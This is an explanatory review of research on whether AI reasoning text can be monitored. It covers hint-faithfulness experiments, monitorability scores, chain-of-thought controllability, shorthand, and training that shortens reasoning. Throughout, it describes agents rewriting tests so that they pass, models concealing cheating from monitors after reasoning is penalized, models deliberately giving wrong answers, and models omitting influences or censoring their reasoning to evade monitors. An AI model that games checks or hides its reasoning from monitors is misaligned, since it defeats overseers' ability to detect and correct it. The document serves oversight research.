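Suppose a customer tells a coding agent that the tests must pass by noon. The agent writes, "I'll change the test so that it always passes," and does so. Without the deadline, it would have fixed the bug, but it never mentions the deadline in its reasoning. The chain of thought is unfaithful because it omits a cause of the decision. A monitor can still catch the cheating because the plan is in the text, but a developer reading the same text wouldn't learn that deadlines make the agent cheat.

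Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues (2026), in *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary*, would call the cheating an outcome and the deadline an influence. A monitor can also look for a process, meaning the steps or topics the model went through. The best-known faithfulness tests look for influences.

### Why hard problems force reasoning into text

Part of the case for trusting the text is the serial-depth argument from Korbak and colleagues: a transformer can take at most one step per layer before it has to write a token. With L layers and N written tokens,

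longest possible sequence of steps ≤ L × N

The formula also gives the minimum number of tokens a model must write. If a problem needs D steps in sequence, a model with L layers needs at least D ÷ L passes. For 10,000 steps and 50 layers, that is 200 passes, so the model must write at least 199 tokens before it can start its answer. If it answers sooner, it has found a shorter method, remembered the answer or guessed. A model with more layers, or one that uses its layers several times per token, could write fewer tokens.

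If the model writes 9,000 tokens, the formula doesn't show which of them contributed to the answer, and 199 tokens are only about 150 words. Later tokens can also draw on the stored vectors for earlier ones, so information passes between tokens without appearing in the text.

The formula also doesn't show that the words mean what they seem to mean. A model could in principle use "apple" to mean that a test was fake and still take just as many steps. So far, though, models mostly use words with their ordinary meanings.

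Korbak and colleagues distinguish between a model needing to think out loud and tending to do so. A model may write out reasoning for an easy question from habit. A monitor can catch a harmful plan that an agent writes down when it could have kept it to itself, but the absence of suspicious writing is weak evidence of safety, because the agent could have done the harmful reasoning in its vectors. Korbak and colleagues think many of the most severe harms would need long reasoning, especially those that involve planning ahead and avoiding detection, but they call this an open question.

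### The hint experiments

In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Turpin and colleagues tested models that predate today's reasoning models. In one test, they gave a model worked examples of multiple-choice questions, with the options reordered so that the correct answer was always in the same position. This made the model more likely to choose that position on a new question, but its explanation gave other reasons.

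In April 2025, Anthropic reported a similar test of two reasoning models, its own Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek's R1. The researchers added a hint to each question. One kind of hint was a sentence saying that a Stanford professor favoured a certain answer, while another put the answer in what looked like the question's metadata. After confirming that the model had used the hint, the researchers checked whether its chain of thought mentioned the hint.

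On average, Claude mentioned the hints it used 25% of the time and R1 39%. For more troubling hints, such as a message that the model had gained unauthorised access to the system and could decide whether to use the answer, the rates were 41% for Claude and 19% for R1.

The unfaithful chains of thought were substantially longer on average than the faithful ones, so the models weren't leaving out the hints to save space. Anthropic also trained an earlier version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet on hard mathematics and coding problems, expecting a model that relied more on its reasoning to report it more fully. Faithfulness rose at first but levelled off at 28% on one set of questions and 20% on another.

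In another experiment, Anthropic rewarded the model for choosing wrong answers that matched the hints. The model learned to do this on more than 99% of questions, but in most of the test environments it mentioned the hints less than 2% of the time. Instead, it often made up an argument for the wrong answer. In Anthropic's illustration, a model sees a hint that fish increases the risk of cancer and argues at length that it does, without mentioning the hint.

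These results are a good reason not to trust a chain of thought just because it contains nothing suspicious. But Anthropic pointed out that the questions were not hard enough to require written reasoning. A hint is also very easy to use, since the model only has to copy a letter.

### Reasoning that the model needs

Scott Emmons and colleagues at Google DeepMind discussed this limitation in their 2025 paper *When chain of thought is necessary, language models struggle to evade monitors*. According to Bürger and colleagues, the paper argues that a model that can work out an answer internally may use its chain of thought only to justify that answer afterward. But if the model needs to write to reach the answer, its working has to be in the text, where a monitor can find it.

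In the Google DeepMind tests that required written reasoning, monitors caught all or nearly all of what they were meant to detect. *Chain-of-Thought Monitoring Can Be Unreliable in Implicit-Influence Settings* (Duzan and Stickland, 2026) reports that models could evade the monitors only with detailed strategies or repeated attempts.

There is also evidence that a hint can lead a model to justify an answer after the fact instead of working it out. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) compares a model's responses to 100 questions with and without a hint suggesting an answer. With the hint, the model wrote about as many steps, but far fewer of them affected its answer. This was true even in the 37 cases where the model would have given the suggested answer anyway. In the five cases where it resisted the hint, the two sets of responses looked almost the same.

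Duzan and Stickland tested whether models would report an influence if they had to reason in writing to act on it. They asked seven reasoning models to make everyday choices, such as which flight to book. They then added a passing remark against the option the model preferred, for instance that people had criticised the airline's labour practices. When the remark changed the model's choice, a monitor told what to look for found the remark's influence in only 12% of the chains of thought.

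The researchers then replaced the remark with a chain of facts scattered through the prompt. In a shortened example, Meridian runs Airline A, Kestrel handles Meridian's ground services, and Kestrel has paid a fine for withholding overtime pay. Most models needed written reasoning to connect six facts, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 needed it only for chains of 15. With these longer chains, detection rose from 12% to 51%.

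Making the reasoning necessary helped a lot, but the monitor still missed about half the cases. A model might write out the connection between the companies and then give price or departure time as the reason for its choice.

### What is the reasoning necessary for?

Bürger and colleagues think a simple division between necessary and unnecessary reasoning is too coarse. A model may need to write in order to solve a problem, but not in order to take account of the one factor that an overseer cares about. They distinguish four levels, using a medical diagnosis and the patient's age as an example:

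| Level | What the model needs written reasoning for | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | possibly nothing | it can diagnose the patient at once |
| 1 | reaching the answer | it must convert laboratory values in writing, but can take account of age in a single pass at the end |
| 2 | handling the factor itself | age slightly biases the written working and can't be added separately |
| 3 | several passes in a row, mainly about the factor | it must work through how age affects the diagnosis |

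To test the middle levels, they gave Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, patient records and asked it to choose among ten thyroid conditions. They counted reasoning as necessary if the model had less than a 1% chance of giving the correct answer without it. For each detail in a record, they compared how often the model was right with the detail and without it:

share of correct answers influenced by the detail ≥ (p₁ − p₀) ÷ p₁

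Here p₁ is the model's accuracy with the detail and p₀ is its accuracy without the detail. Suppose the model is right 50% of the time when the record gives the patient's sex, and 40% of the time when it doesn't. Then the patient's sex influenced at least (50 − 40) ÷ 50, or 20%, of the correct answers. If the chains of thought properly reflected this influence, at least 20% of the chains of thought that led to correct answers would use the patient's sex as a reason.

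In the experiment, the minimum was 19% for the patient's sex and 24% for a field called "query on thyroxine". The chains of thought almost never used either as a reason. Many listed all the patient's details at the start, but the researchers didn't count that as reporting an influence.

Bürger and colleagues then checked whether the model could have used these details only at the last moment. They took chains of thought written without the detail, stopped each one where the answer had settled, added the detail to the record and asked for the answer. Adding the detail this late had about 7% of the effect of including it from the start for the patient's sex, and about 14% for the thyroxine field. Most of the influence must therefore have worked through the written reasoning, though a reader couldn't see it there and the researchers don't know how it worked.

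This is good evidence that necessary reasoning can still be unfaithful, at least in small models (the largest in the study had 31 billion weights). But a model may need many steps to work out a plan to deceive someone, unlike a slight lean towards one diagnosis. Bürger and colleagues expect monitors to do better when a model must spend enough consecutive passes on what the monitors are looking for, and they think the Google DeepMind tests probably required this.

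### Influences from remarks and tools

Many tests of monitors order a model to misbehave in secret, which may make the monitors look better than they are. Duzan and Stickland compared their casual remarks with direct instructions to act on the same information and conceal it. With the instructions, the monitor detected 60% to 94% of the changes in behaviour, because models tended to mention the instructions in their reasoning. With casual remarks, detection was 41 to 46 percentage points lower in two of the four kinds of task, 11 points lower in a third, and about the same in the fourth, open-ended coding.

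When the researchers told models to stay focused, as a developer might to reduce bias, detection on the everyday choices fell from 16% to 5%, although the remarks still changed the models' behaviour. The monitor received only summaries of the Claude models' reasoning, so it may have missed influences that the full text would have shown.

Brodsky's September 2026 Science News article, *Innocent-looking AI reasoning can make bad behavior harder to catch*, reports on research suggesting that monitoring can fail when a model's reasoning is the main clue to a problem. The flight bookings are difficult to monitor because choosing one airline over another looks normal, whereas an edited test file looks suspicious whatever the agent writes.

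Agents also get much of their information from tools, such as an email search, and they are less likely to acknowledge the influence of this information than the influence of a user's message. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) tested this with 15 open-weight models in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*. They used questions with two sides, such as a county board's vote on resettling Afghan refugees, and gave the models evidence of a person's preference, for example for conservative politics. They put the same evidence either in the user's message or in the result of a tool call. When an answer matched the preference, they checked whether the chain of thought stated a decision to tailor the answer to it.

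All 15 models stated this decision less often when the evidence came from a tool. The gap ranged from 8 percentage points for GLM 5.2 to 77 for OLMo 3.1-32B. The models also stated the decision less often when they had to infer the preference from raw material, such as emails or browsing history, than when a summary gave the preference explicitly.

Gema and colleagues also calculated how often an answer matched the preference without any stated decision:

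silent matches = share of answers that match × (1 − share of those that state the decision)

If half the answers match and 30% of those state the decision, the other 70% are silent matches, which make up 35% of all answers. For every model, the share of silent matches was higher with tools than with user messages, by 3 to 21 percentage points.

Some silent matches may be coincidences. Each question had two sides, and between 43% and 58% of answers matched the preference, so a model could often have matched it without using the evidence. The researchers reduced this problem by excluding cases where the model took a firm position without evidence of a preference. But if models use tool results less often than user messages, coincidence could still explain part of the gap.

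Asking the models to say where their information came from was not a reliable fix. It narrowed the gap in silent matches for seven models and widened it for four. In four of the seven models where it narrowed, the main reason was that silent matches became more common with user messages.

### The sceptics' case

Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2026) argue in *Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!* that it is a mistake to treat a model's written reasoning as a record of thinking. They prefer the term "intermediate tokens" because they think the name "reasoning" gives people false confidence in the text. Training usually doesn't directly optimize these tokens, so the researchers see no reason to expect them to be an accurate account of anything.

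Skeptics' best evidence comes from experiments that controlled the text models learned from. For *Beyond Semantics*, Subbarao Kambhampati's group at Arizona State University trained transformers on problems, their solutions and step-by-step records of A* search, a standard method of finding the shortest path. Models trained on correct records still wrote invalid steps on the way to correct solutions. Models trained on records that had nothing to do with the problems did about as well, and sometimes better on unfamiliar problems. The later version of *Beyond Semantics* reports that reinforcement learning made the solutions more accurate without making the steps more valid.

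Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) describes two findings. In 2024, researchers at New York University showed that strings of dots could work in place of a readable chain of thought. A year later, researchers at Northeastern University and the University of California, Berkeley found that 30% to 60% of the steps that leading open models wrote for mathematics questions had very little effect on the models' answers.

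The experiment with dots is consistent with the serial-depth argument. Each dot gives the model another position where it can do calculations in parallel. But if the model always writes a dot, the dot can't carry a result from the top layer back to the bottom, so it can't make the sequence of steps any longer. The experiment still shows that a model can benefit from extra tokens even when a reader can learn nothing from them.

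Kambhampati's working hypothesis is that the reasoning tokens help a model retrieve something close to the answer from what it learned in training. He compares this to mumbling to jog your memory. The words may help even if they don't describe how you remembered.

It is unclear how far these findings apply to the best current models. The A* experiments used transformers trained on records of a search algorithm, while commercial models learn from a vast amount of human writing before they learn to reason. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI told Quanta Magazine that Apple's earlier critical results came from a quirk of models that are now obsolete, and that "the model is reasoning like a human would".

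Bubeck pointed to the chain of thought OpenAI released for its May 2026 solution of the unit distance problem, a famous question in mathematics. The released version was a summary that two human experts had rewritten with the help of another model, so outsiders can't use it to check how closely the original text followed the model's calculations.

OpenAI's decision to hide o1's reasoning is weak evidence that people can't interpret it, though sceptics such as Kambhampati and colleagues treat it as an admission. OpenAI had commercial reasons to hide the text, and it relies on the same text to monitor its models.

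### Does a monitor need the text to be thought?

A monitor can use the text even if the sceptics are right, as long as the text predicts what the model will do. If agents that write "Let's hack" usually go on to cheat, the phrase is a useful warning whether or not it helped cause the cheating. OpenAI gives the example of an agent that might have planted a bug in 10,000 lines of new code. A reviewer could easily miss the bug, but a remark in the chain of thought could reveal it.

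Developers can measure this benefit by running a monitor with and without the reasoning. The benefit was large when OpenAI's monitors looked for cheating, but Gema and colleagues found very little when monitors looked for answers tailored to someone's preference. They measured how often a monitor gave a higher score to a randomly chosen tailored answer than to a randomly chosen untailored one. Guessing would score 50%, and GPT-5.6 Luna scored 71% to 73% when it could read the reasoning. Access to the reasoning raised its score by only one or two points when the preference came from the user's message, and did not clearly improve it when the preference came from a tool.

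Developers can't assume a monitor that catches cheating will also catch hidden influences. They also have to repeat the tests for each new model, because a phrase that often came before cheating in one model may be rare in the next.

Reasoning text that predicts behavior is also better for detecting misbehavior than for showing that a model is safe. If an agent cheats in 10 of every 100 tasks and writes "Let's hack" in half of those, but never when it is honest, every task with the phrase involves cheating. Five of the 95 tasks without it also involve cheating, so the phrase's absence lowers the estimated chance of cheating only from 10% to about 5%. It would be much stronger evidence of honesty if the agent couldn't cheat without writing out a plan that the monitor could understand.

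## Is a longer chain of thought easier or harder to check?

A longer chain of thought is usually easier for a monitoring model to check, because it contains more evidence of what the monitored model is doing. Models are also less able to control what they write in a longer chain. But training can weaken both effects by making the reasoning shorter, more cryptic or more presentable.

### Scoring a monitor

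OpenAI tested the effect of length in *Monitoring Monitorability*, its December 2025 study. In each test, one model does a task and a second, the monitor, answers a question about what the first one did. OpenAI built 13 evaluations of this kind, with 24 task environments between them. They fall into three groups:

| Kind of test | What the researchers set up | What the monitor has to detect |
|---|---|---|
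| Intervention | a change to the input, such as an added hint | whether the change influenced the answer |
| Process | a problem with only a few valid solutions, such as a proof that needs a certain theorem | which steps the model took |
| Outcome-property | a task whose result shows whether the model did something, such as cheat on a coding test | whether the model did it |

The main score is called g-mean²:

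g-mean² = true positive rate × true negative rate

The true positive rate is the share of real cases the monitor flags, and the true negative rate is the share of innocent cases it doesn't flag. Suppose a model cheats in 100 runs and works honestly in another 100. A monitor that flags 80 of the cheating runs and 10 of the honest ones scores 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. A monitor that flags every run scores 1 × 0 = 0, and one that flags half of them at random scores 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25.

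Intervention tests need an adjustment, because a model may choose the hinted answer for reasons other than the hint. OpenAI calculates the minimum share of hinted answers that the hint caused, using the formula Bürger and colleagues used for patients' details. Nobody can tell which answers these are, so if the minimum is 75%, the monitor gets the maximum true-positive score by flagging 75% of the hinted answers.

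Monitoring scores can be misleading when a hint has little effect on the model's answers. OpenAI runs each question 30 times with the hint and 30 times without it, and a hint that does nothing will still seem to work about half the time. The original study kept those questions. In a test of whether a monitor could spot a model giving wrong answers on purpose, the score appeared to fall late in training. Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*, traced the fall to noise. By then the model rarely gave wrong answers on purpose, so the monitor had almost nothing to find. They now use 60% of the runs to choose questions where the hint has a clear effect, and calculate the score from the other 40%.

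### More reasoning, more evidence

OpenAI found that its models became more monitorable as they reasoned for longer. Its study also covered three models from other developers that show their full reasoning, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and OpenAI concluded that most leading models were fairly monitorable. But monitors did very badly on Scruples, a test of whether a model's reasoning reveals that it is telling users what they want to hear.

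In two large reinforcement learning runs that OpenAI tested, monitorability rose in the early steps and then changed little. OpenAI warned that two runs were not much evidence and that much larger runs might give different results.

In Anthropic's hint experiments, unfaithful chains of thought were longer on average than faithful ones. This seems to conflict with OpenAI's results on length, but OpenAI varied how much a model reasoned, while Anthropic compared different answers from a model. Some of those answers may have been long because the model was constructing an argument for a choice it had already made. A model can become easier to monitor when it reasons more, even if its unfaithful chains of thought are longer on average than its faithful ones.

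OpenAI also tried to get more text from models after they had answered by asking follow-up questions such as "Did you do something sketchy?" The monitor then saw both the original reasoning and the new reasoning. This improved monitorability, especially for models that had reasoned little the first time, and repeating the question helped further. The gain was smaller when the monitor saw the model's reply to the follow-up but not the reasoning behind it.

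GPT-6 Astra often writes shorter chains of thought than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI found that Astra's chains were harder to monitor than Sol's at most lengths, but that the gap narrowed as the chains got longer. In three of the tests, including one where the model carries out a secret task alongside an ordinary one, the gap largely closed when both models wrote longer chains of equal length. So most of the decline in monitorability from Sol to Astra comes from Astra writing too little.

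Chain length does not fully explain why Astra's reasoning is hard to check. In a test with health questions, a patient's opinion shifted Astra's answers, but even its long reasoning presented what looked like an independent medical argument. In short chains of thought about impossible coding tasks, Astra often described a cheat as ordinary code cleanup, while Sol more openly wrote that it was bypassing a restriction.

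Astra looks even worse when compared with Sol at the same effort setting. At medium effort, Astra writes much shorter chains of thought, so a customer who switched from Sol to Astra without changing the setting would give the monitor much less to read.

### A smaller model that reasons for longer

A bigger model does more calculation for each token, so it can do more of its reasoning in its internal vectors. To see how this affects monitoring, OpenAI trained a family of models that differed by up to about a hundredfold in the computing used for pretraining, the first stage, in which a model learns from a large body of text. It then gave each model the same reinforcement learning on mathematics, science and coding.

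OpenAI found that a smaller model run at higher reasoning effort was easier to monitor than a large model run at low effort, and did almost as well on the tasks. A developer could therefore run the smaller model instead, but it would use more computing, which OpenAI calls a monitorability tax. The researchers trained each model only once, and the medium-sized one didn't fit the trend, so the size of the tax is uncertain.

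They left waiting time out of the comparison, and that is where fast hardware matters. Suppose the large model does ten times as much arithmetic per token as the small one. The large model solves a problem in 1,000 tokens and the small one needs 20,000. Counting the large model's work on one token as one unit, and using a monitor as big as the large model, the costs are:

| | Large model, 1,000 tokens | Small model, 20,000 tokens |
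|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic for writing | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| Arithmetic for monitoring | 1,000 | 20,000 |
| Time at 50 tokens per second | 20 seconds | 6 minutes 40 seconds |
| Time at 750 tokens per second | 1.3 seconds | 27 seconds |

These numbers are invented, but they illustrate how faster chips could make the more monitorable option practical. Few people would wait nearly seven minutes for an answer they could have in 20 seconds, but 27 seconds might be acceptable. The monitor in this example, however, uses ten times as much compute as the model it watches. A monitor the size of the small model would cut the total for writing and monitoring from 22,000 units to 4,000, though it would probably miss more.

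### Can a model control a long chain of thought?

A longer chain of thought helps a monitor only if the model can't control what it writes there. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* introduced CoT-Control, a set of more than 13,000 tasks that measure this ability. Each task combines a problem from an existing benchmark with an instruction to write the reasoning in a certain way, such as without certain words, in lowercase letters only, or with a given word added to every sentence. CoT controllability is the share of chains of thought that follow the instruction.

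All 13 models did badly, with the leading ones scoring between 0.1% and 15.4%. Models often wrote that they were breaking the instruction and then kept breaking it. Telling them someone was monitoring their reasoning raised the scores only slightly. Larger models had somewhat more control, but models of any size had less when they reasoned for longer. Reinforcement learning also reduced control, and one small open model's score fell more than tenfold during training.

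Six months later, the scores for Astra were very different. OpenAI compared chains of thought of similar length, between 750 and 1,250 tokens:

| Model | Chains of thought that followed the instruction |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 1.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 16.1% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 60.9% |

In one example, GPT-5.5 and Astra were told to alternate uppercase and lowercase letters while solving a physics problem. GPT-5.5 spent much of its reasoning on whether to follow the instruction, and then did not follow it. Astra alternated its letters from the first word and got the right answer. When told to think about anything except a trivia question, Astra described sunlight on a wooden desk and still answered the question correctly.

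Control also increased during Astra's reinforcement learning, the opposite of the earlier pattern. OpenAI is still investigating the cause. It is fairly confident that it did not put significant direct pressure on the reasoning text, and says control rose as Astra got better at solving problems without writing anything. The Stack quotes Tomek Korbak, who worked on CoT-Control, as being "deeply worried by the trend of decreasing CoT monitorability".

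Length still limits what Astra can do. If its chance of following an instruction through each 1,000 tokens were 60.9%, and each stretch were independent, its chance of lasting 10,000 tokens would be 0.609¹⁰, or about 0.7%. That estimate is probably too low, and so too reassuring, because mistakes aren't spread evenly. In *The First Few Tokens Matter*, Van Deventer, Troitskii and Ruis (2026) found that when open models failed to follow four kinds of instruction, including writing in capitals, about 98% of the failed chains of thought went wrong at the first token. Two of the models almost always began with "Okay", whatever the instruction.

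A low score can therefore partly reflect a model's habit of starting in the same way. A model would not need to change its opening to leave out an incriminating fact, so tests of capital letters may underestimate its ability to omit one.

Van Deventer and colleagues also found that leaving things out seems to be a separate skill from adding text or changing its style. Across 12 models, those that were better at adding text tended to be better at changing style too, but were no better, and often worse, at avoiding words. On physics problems where a monitor had to identify the theorems a model had used, models that were better at avoiding words were harder to monitor (a rank correlation of −0.55, where −1 is a perfect inverse relationship), while those that were better at adding text or changing style were easier to monitor. With only 12 models this is weak evidence, but it suggests that a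 single controllability score can obscure how well a model avoids words, which is the skill that matters most for monitoring.

The AI Security Institute has tested how well models can leave specified content out of their reasoning when told to. In its tests of Astra before release, the model followed the instruction in 93% of samples, compared with 48% for Sol, but control again fell considerably over longer reasoning. In December 2026, the institute published results for a wider range of models. According to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控* (2026), a Chinese news report on these results, recent models are better at this than older ones but still struggle to keep doing it when the reasoning runs to tens of thousands of words. The institute explicitly told every model it tested to leave something out, and it has no figures for how often models do so in ordinary use.

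In the institute's full report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) write that some properties behind monitorability are weakening faster than they expected. Models today are worse at censoring their reasoning when it is long, but the length at which they lose control of it may keep rising.

### Shorthand and mixed languages

Monitoring can fail because the relevant information is missing from the text, or because the monitor can't understand it. Guan and colleagues call the second problem a failure of legibility. A model can skip steps and still be legible. For example, a model that multiplies large numbers without writing out 2 × 2 = 4 is still easy to follow, because the monitor can fill in that step.

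Reasoning that mixes languages, as DeepSeek's R1-Zero's does, is inconvenient for people to read, but a monitoring model that can process both languages can probably interpret it. Private shorthand is a bigger problem because it may be unintelligible to every outside reader.

The AI Security Institute saw signs of shorthand in Astra, which reasons in a more compressed style than Sol or GPT-5.5. The institute could generally follow Astra's raw reasoning, but found unclear phrases more often than before. It expects that some but not all of these phrases would make sense to a reader who knew the context, such as OpenAI's internal categories for cybersecurity requests. OpenAI published these observations without a count of the unclear phrases, so outsiders can't tell how common they are.

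Astra's reasoning may also become less legible in the later turns of a task with many steps, though the evidence is preliminary. If so, a monitor could have plenty of text to read from a long agent task but find the last part the hardest to understand. The institute did its main analysis on single-turn tasks, where this couldn't happen.

### Training models to write less

Developers often train models to use fewer tokens. OpenAI's 2025 study named limits on reasoning length as one way that reinforcement learning could damage monitorability. Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability*, tested this on three open models with 4 to 8 billion weights. They trained the models on competition mathematics in three ways:

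- **ThinkPrune** cuts off every attempt at a fixed length. An attempt that would have fitted anyway loses nothing.
- **L1** puts a target in the prompt, such as "Think for 1,000 tokens", and takes off points for missing it in either direction.
- **Group length penalty** rewards correct attempts that are shorter than the model's other attempts at the same problem.

The third method adds a score for length to the reward for a correct answer:

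length score = 0.5 − (length − shortest) ÷ (longest − shortest)

If the attempts range from 2,000 to 10,000 tokens, a correct attempt of 2,000 tokens scores +0.5, one of 4,000 scores +0.25, and one of 10,000 scores −0.5. A wrong attempt never gets a bonus for being short.

The researchers measured faithfulness by how well the chain of thought helped other models predict what the trained model would do next. A predictor saw one question and the trained model's answer, then guessed its answer to a similar question, first without the chain of thought and then with it:

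faithfulness score = (accuracy with the text − accuracy without it) ÷ (1 − accuracy without it)

If the text raises accuracy from 60% to 74%, the score is 0.14 ÷ 0.40, or 35%. It fell significantly in 11 of the 15 combinations of model and training setting. Three cases show the range:

| Model and method | Reduction in length | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo3-7B, L1 | about 70% | 38.4% | about 21% |
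| Qwen3-4B, group length penalty | 75% | 32.7% | 23.0% |
| Qwen3-8B, group length penalty | 65% | 29.8% | 33.1% |

The losses came mainly from the models becoming less consistent, so that no explanation could have predicted their answers reliably. Before training, Olmo3-7B predicted diabetes for every patient whose glucose was in the diabetic range and for only 1% of the others. After one version of L1 training, it predicted diabetes in about half of its answers for patients with slightly raised glucose and a quarter for those with normal glucose. Its reasoning still presented slightly raised glucose as the main risk factor. Someone reading a single chain of thought could not have noticed the change.

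Monitorability declined less. The researchers told the models about a user's opinions, or that most colleagues favoured a certain diagnosis, and asked a monitor whether this had changed the answer. The models mentioned these influences about as often in the shortened chains of thought as in the originals, probably because one sentence is enough to do so. Monitorability sometimes fell when the training shortened the text very heavily. The drop depended on how much shorter the text was than the same model's original reasoning, not on its length in tokens. A model that writes 2,000 tokens after heavy compression may therefore be harder to monitor than one that has always written 1,000.

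The models in this study were small, and it tested only two kinds of influence on their answers. A developer that kept training a model to reason more briefly could shorten its reasoning further. *RecGPT-Mobile-V2 Technical Report* (2026), which describes a recommendation model that suggests search queries, reports that a constant penalty on length eventually removed the visible reasoning. The report also warns against rewarding a model for hitting an exact length, because the model can fill the space with repetition, which would give a monitor more text to read without adding evidence.

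### Penalizing bad thoughts

A developer who sees "Let's hack" in a model's reasoning may want to train the model to stop thinking that way. OpenAI found in 2025 that this can backfire, and the way rewards work explains why. Suppose a model earns 1 point for passing a coding test and loses 1 point if a monitor finds a plan to cheat in its reasoning. The task is hard, so an honest attempt passes only 30% of the time:

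| What the model does | Average reward |
|---|---|
| Cheats and writes down the plan | 1 − 1 = 0 |
| Tries honestly | 0.3 |
| Cheats without writing down the plan | 1 |

With the penalty, honesty gets more reward than open cheating, but hidden cheating gets even more. If the model ever happens to hide its cheating, training will reinforce that. The monitor's alarms will then stop, as they would if the model had become honest, so the developer can't tell from the alarms which has happened.

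Pressure can also reach the reasoning by accident, and *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) lists several ways this can happen. A program meant to grade only the answer may also receive the chain of thought. Even if it doesn't, the same model writes both texts, so what it learns about writing acceptable answers can carry over into its reasoning. The paper adds that a reward that doesn't match what the developer wanted can also put pressure on the reasoning.

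OpenAI has made the first of these mistakes by accidentally grading the reasoning of some of its models. It investigated and concluded that this was unlikely to have much effect on how well their reasoning can be monitored. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* estimates that OpenAI's evidence removed about 80% of the extra concern the incident would otherwise have caused. Weak or brief pressure may do little damage, but nobody knows how much pressure it takes before a model starts to hide things.

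Some safety methods deliberately train the model's reasoning. In process supervision, for example, a developer rewards good reasoning steps as well as good answers. Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026), from an industry body for leading AI companies, says such training might be the right choice even if it makes the reasoning text less useful for monitoring. The developer would lose some ability to detect bad reasoning, but the model would do less of it if the method works.

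### Longer reasoning on faster chips

A faster chip makes the reasoning itself easier to check only if people use the extra speed to let the model reason for longer. Astra writes about 270 reasoning tokens at medium effort and 9,000 at max, as estimated from its waiting times. It often leaves out the evidence at the shorter length, but its monitorability mostly recovers at the longer one. To keep something out of its reasoning at max effort, it would also have to control over thirty times as much text.

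A longer chain of thought is not always easier to check. Monitors can still miss misbehaviour in the middle of a very long record, as Anthropic's did. The extra length helps only if it comes from the model working on the problem, not from a reward for padding. And if a company uses faster inference to give quicker answers rather than to allow longer reasoning, running Astra at low effort, the monitor gets only about 150 tokens.

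## Will models stop writing their reasoning down?

GPT-6 Astra writes about 150 reasoning tokens at low effort, but it can answer many hard questions with no written reasoning. The range of questions that models can answer this way grew quickly in 2026, though they still have to write out their work on long or very difficult tasks. Training that makes models better at answering immediately could reduce written reasoning further, as could new designs that carry intermediate results forward as vectors instead of words.

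### What models can solve at once

No-CoT capability is what a model can solve when it must answer immediately. To measure it, researchers tell the model to give only its answer, check that it wrote no reasoning tokens, and estimate how long each problem would take a person. They then fit a curve to the results to find the model's time horizon, which is how long a person would take on problems the model gets right half the time.

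The AI Security Institute has done this with mathematics problems. According to the Chinese news site 凤凰网, the institute reported in December 2026 that Astra could solve problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The best earlier model it had tested could solve problems that would take such a student about 6 minutes.

The institute had also tested Astra before its release in September. *Astra is hard to monitor*, a post on the discussion site LessWrong, puts that earlier estimate at about 30 minutes, compared with the 5 to 9 minutes expected from Astra's general ability. The institute had little time for the test and warned that the figure might be too high, because Astra might have seen some of the problems in training.

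A separate study, *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT time horizon*, used 37 sets of problems from many fields. OpenAI doesn't let outsiders switch Astra's reasoning off, so the researchers ran it at low effort with an instruction to answer from recall. Its progress since GPT-5.5 was very uneven:

| Problems answered with no written reasoning | GPT-5.5 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Following a chain of lookups | 63% | 100% |
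| Chess puzzles | 34% | 78% |
| Competition mathematics | 39% | 77% |
| ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract visual puzzles | 1% | 55% |
| Sudoku | 25% | 31% |
| Crosswords | 14% | 24% |
| KenKen, an arithmetic grid puzzle | 3% | 15% |

Duzan and Stickland used chains of facts to make models reason in writing, and six links were enough for most of the models they tested. Astra followed chains of up to ten lookups without a mistake, so six links might not be enough to make it write its reasoning down.

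The curve that gives the time horizon has this form:

chance of a correct answer = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)^s)

Here t is the time a person would need, h is the time horizon, and s is how steeply the model's success falls as problems get longer. Astra scored at least 98% on ten of the sets, so there were too few problems it couldn't do to show where it begins to fail. Fitted to the 31 sets with one-token answers, the curve gave a horizon of two and a half hours, with enormous uncertainty. The researchers then added ten imaginary sets, with problems of 2 to 96 hours, and assumed that Astra would get all of them wrong:

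| | Real problems only | With ten imaginary sets |
|---|---|---|
| Length of problem Astra gets right 50% of the time | 2.5 hours | 19 minutes |
| Length of problem Astra gets right 80% of the time | 1 minute | 1.5 minutes |

They think the true 50% horizon is probably between 15 and 40 minutes, compared with about 3 minutes for GPT-5.5. One commenter objected that Astra might well solve some problems that take two to four hours, and would say only that the horizon is above 8 minutes.

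The 80% figures hardly depend on the imaginary problems. On this mixture of tasks, Astra can reliably do about a minute of human work without writing, and has a fair chance at much longer problems. With the second curve, its chance on a one-hour problem is about 34%. On the competition mathematics alone, its horizon was 15 to 24 minutes, depending on the method of calculation, which is not far from the institute's estimate of 40 minutes. On KenKen it was between 15 and 32 seconds. The institute's estimate is for mathematics and may not apply to other tasks, such as planning a break-in.

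### Meaningless tokens can help too

A model that isn't allowed to write its reasoning can still benefit from extra tokens. In a filler-token experiment, researchers put meaningless text after the question, such as the numbers from 1 to 500, and ask for the answer at once. The model calculates vectors for each filler token and can use those vectors to hold intermediate results. Older models generally needed special training to benefit from filler tokens, but some recent ones don't.

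The same study tried this on Astra. On competition mathematics, where its accuracy without filler was 77.1%, the results were:

| Numbers added after the problem | Change in accuracy (percentage points) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | +2.1 | 0.3 to 3.9 |
| 50 | +6.5 | 4.5 to 8.6 |
| 100 | +9.5 | 7.5 to 11.5 |
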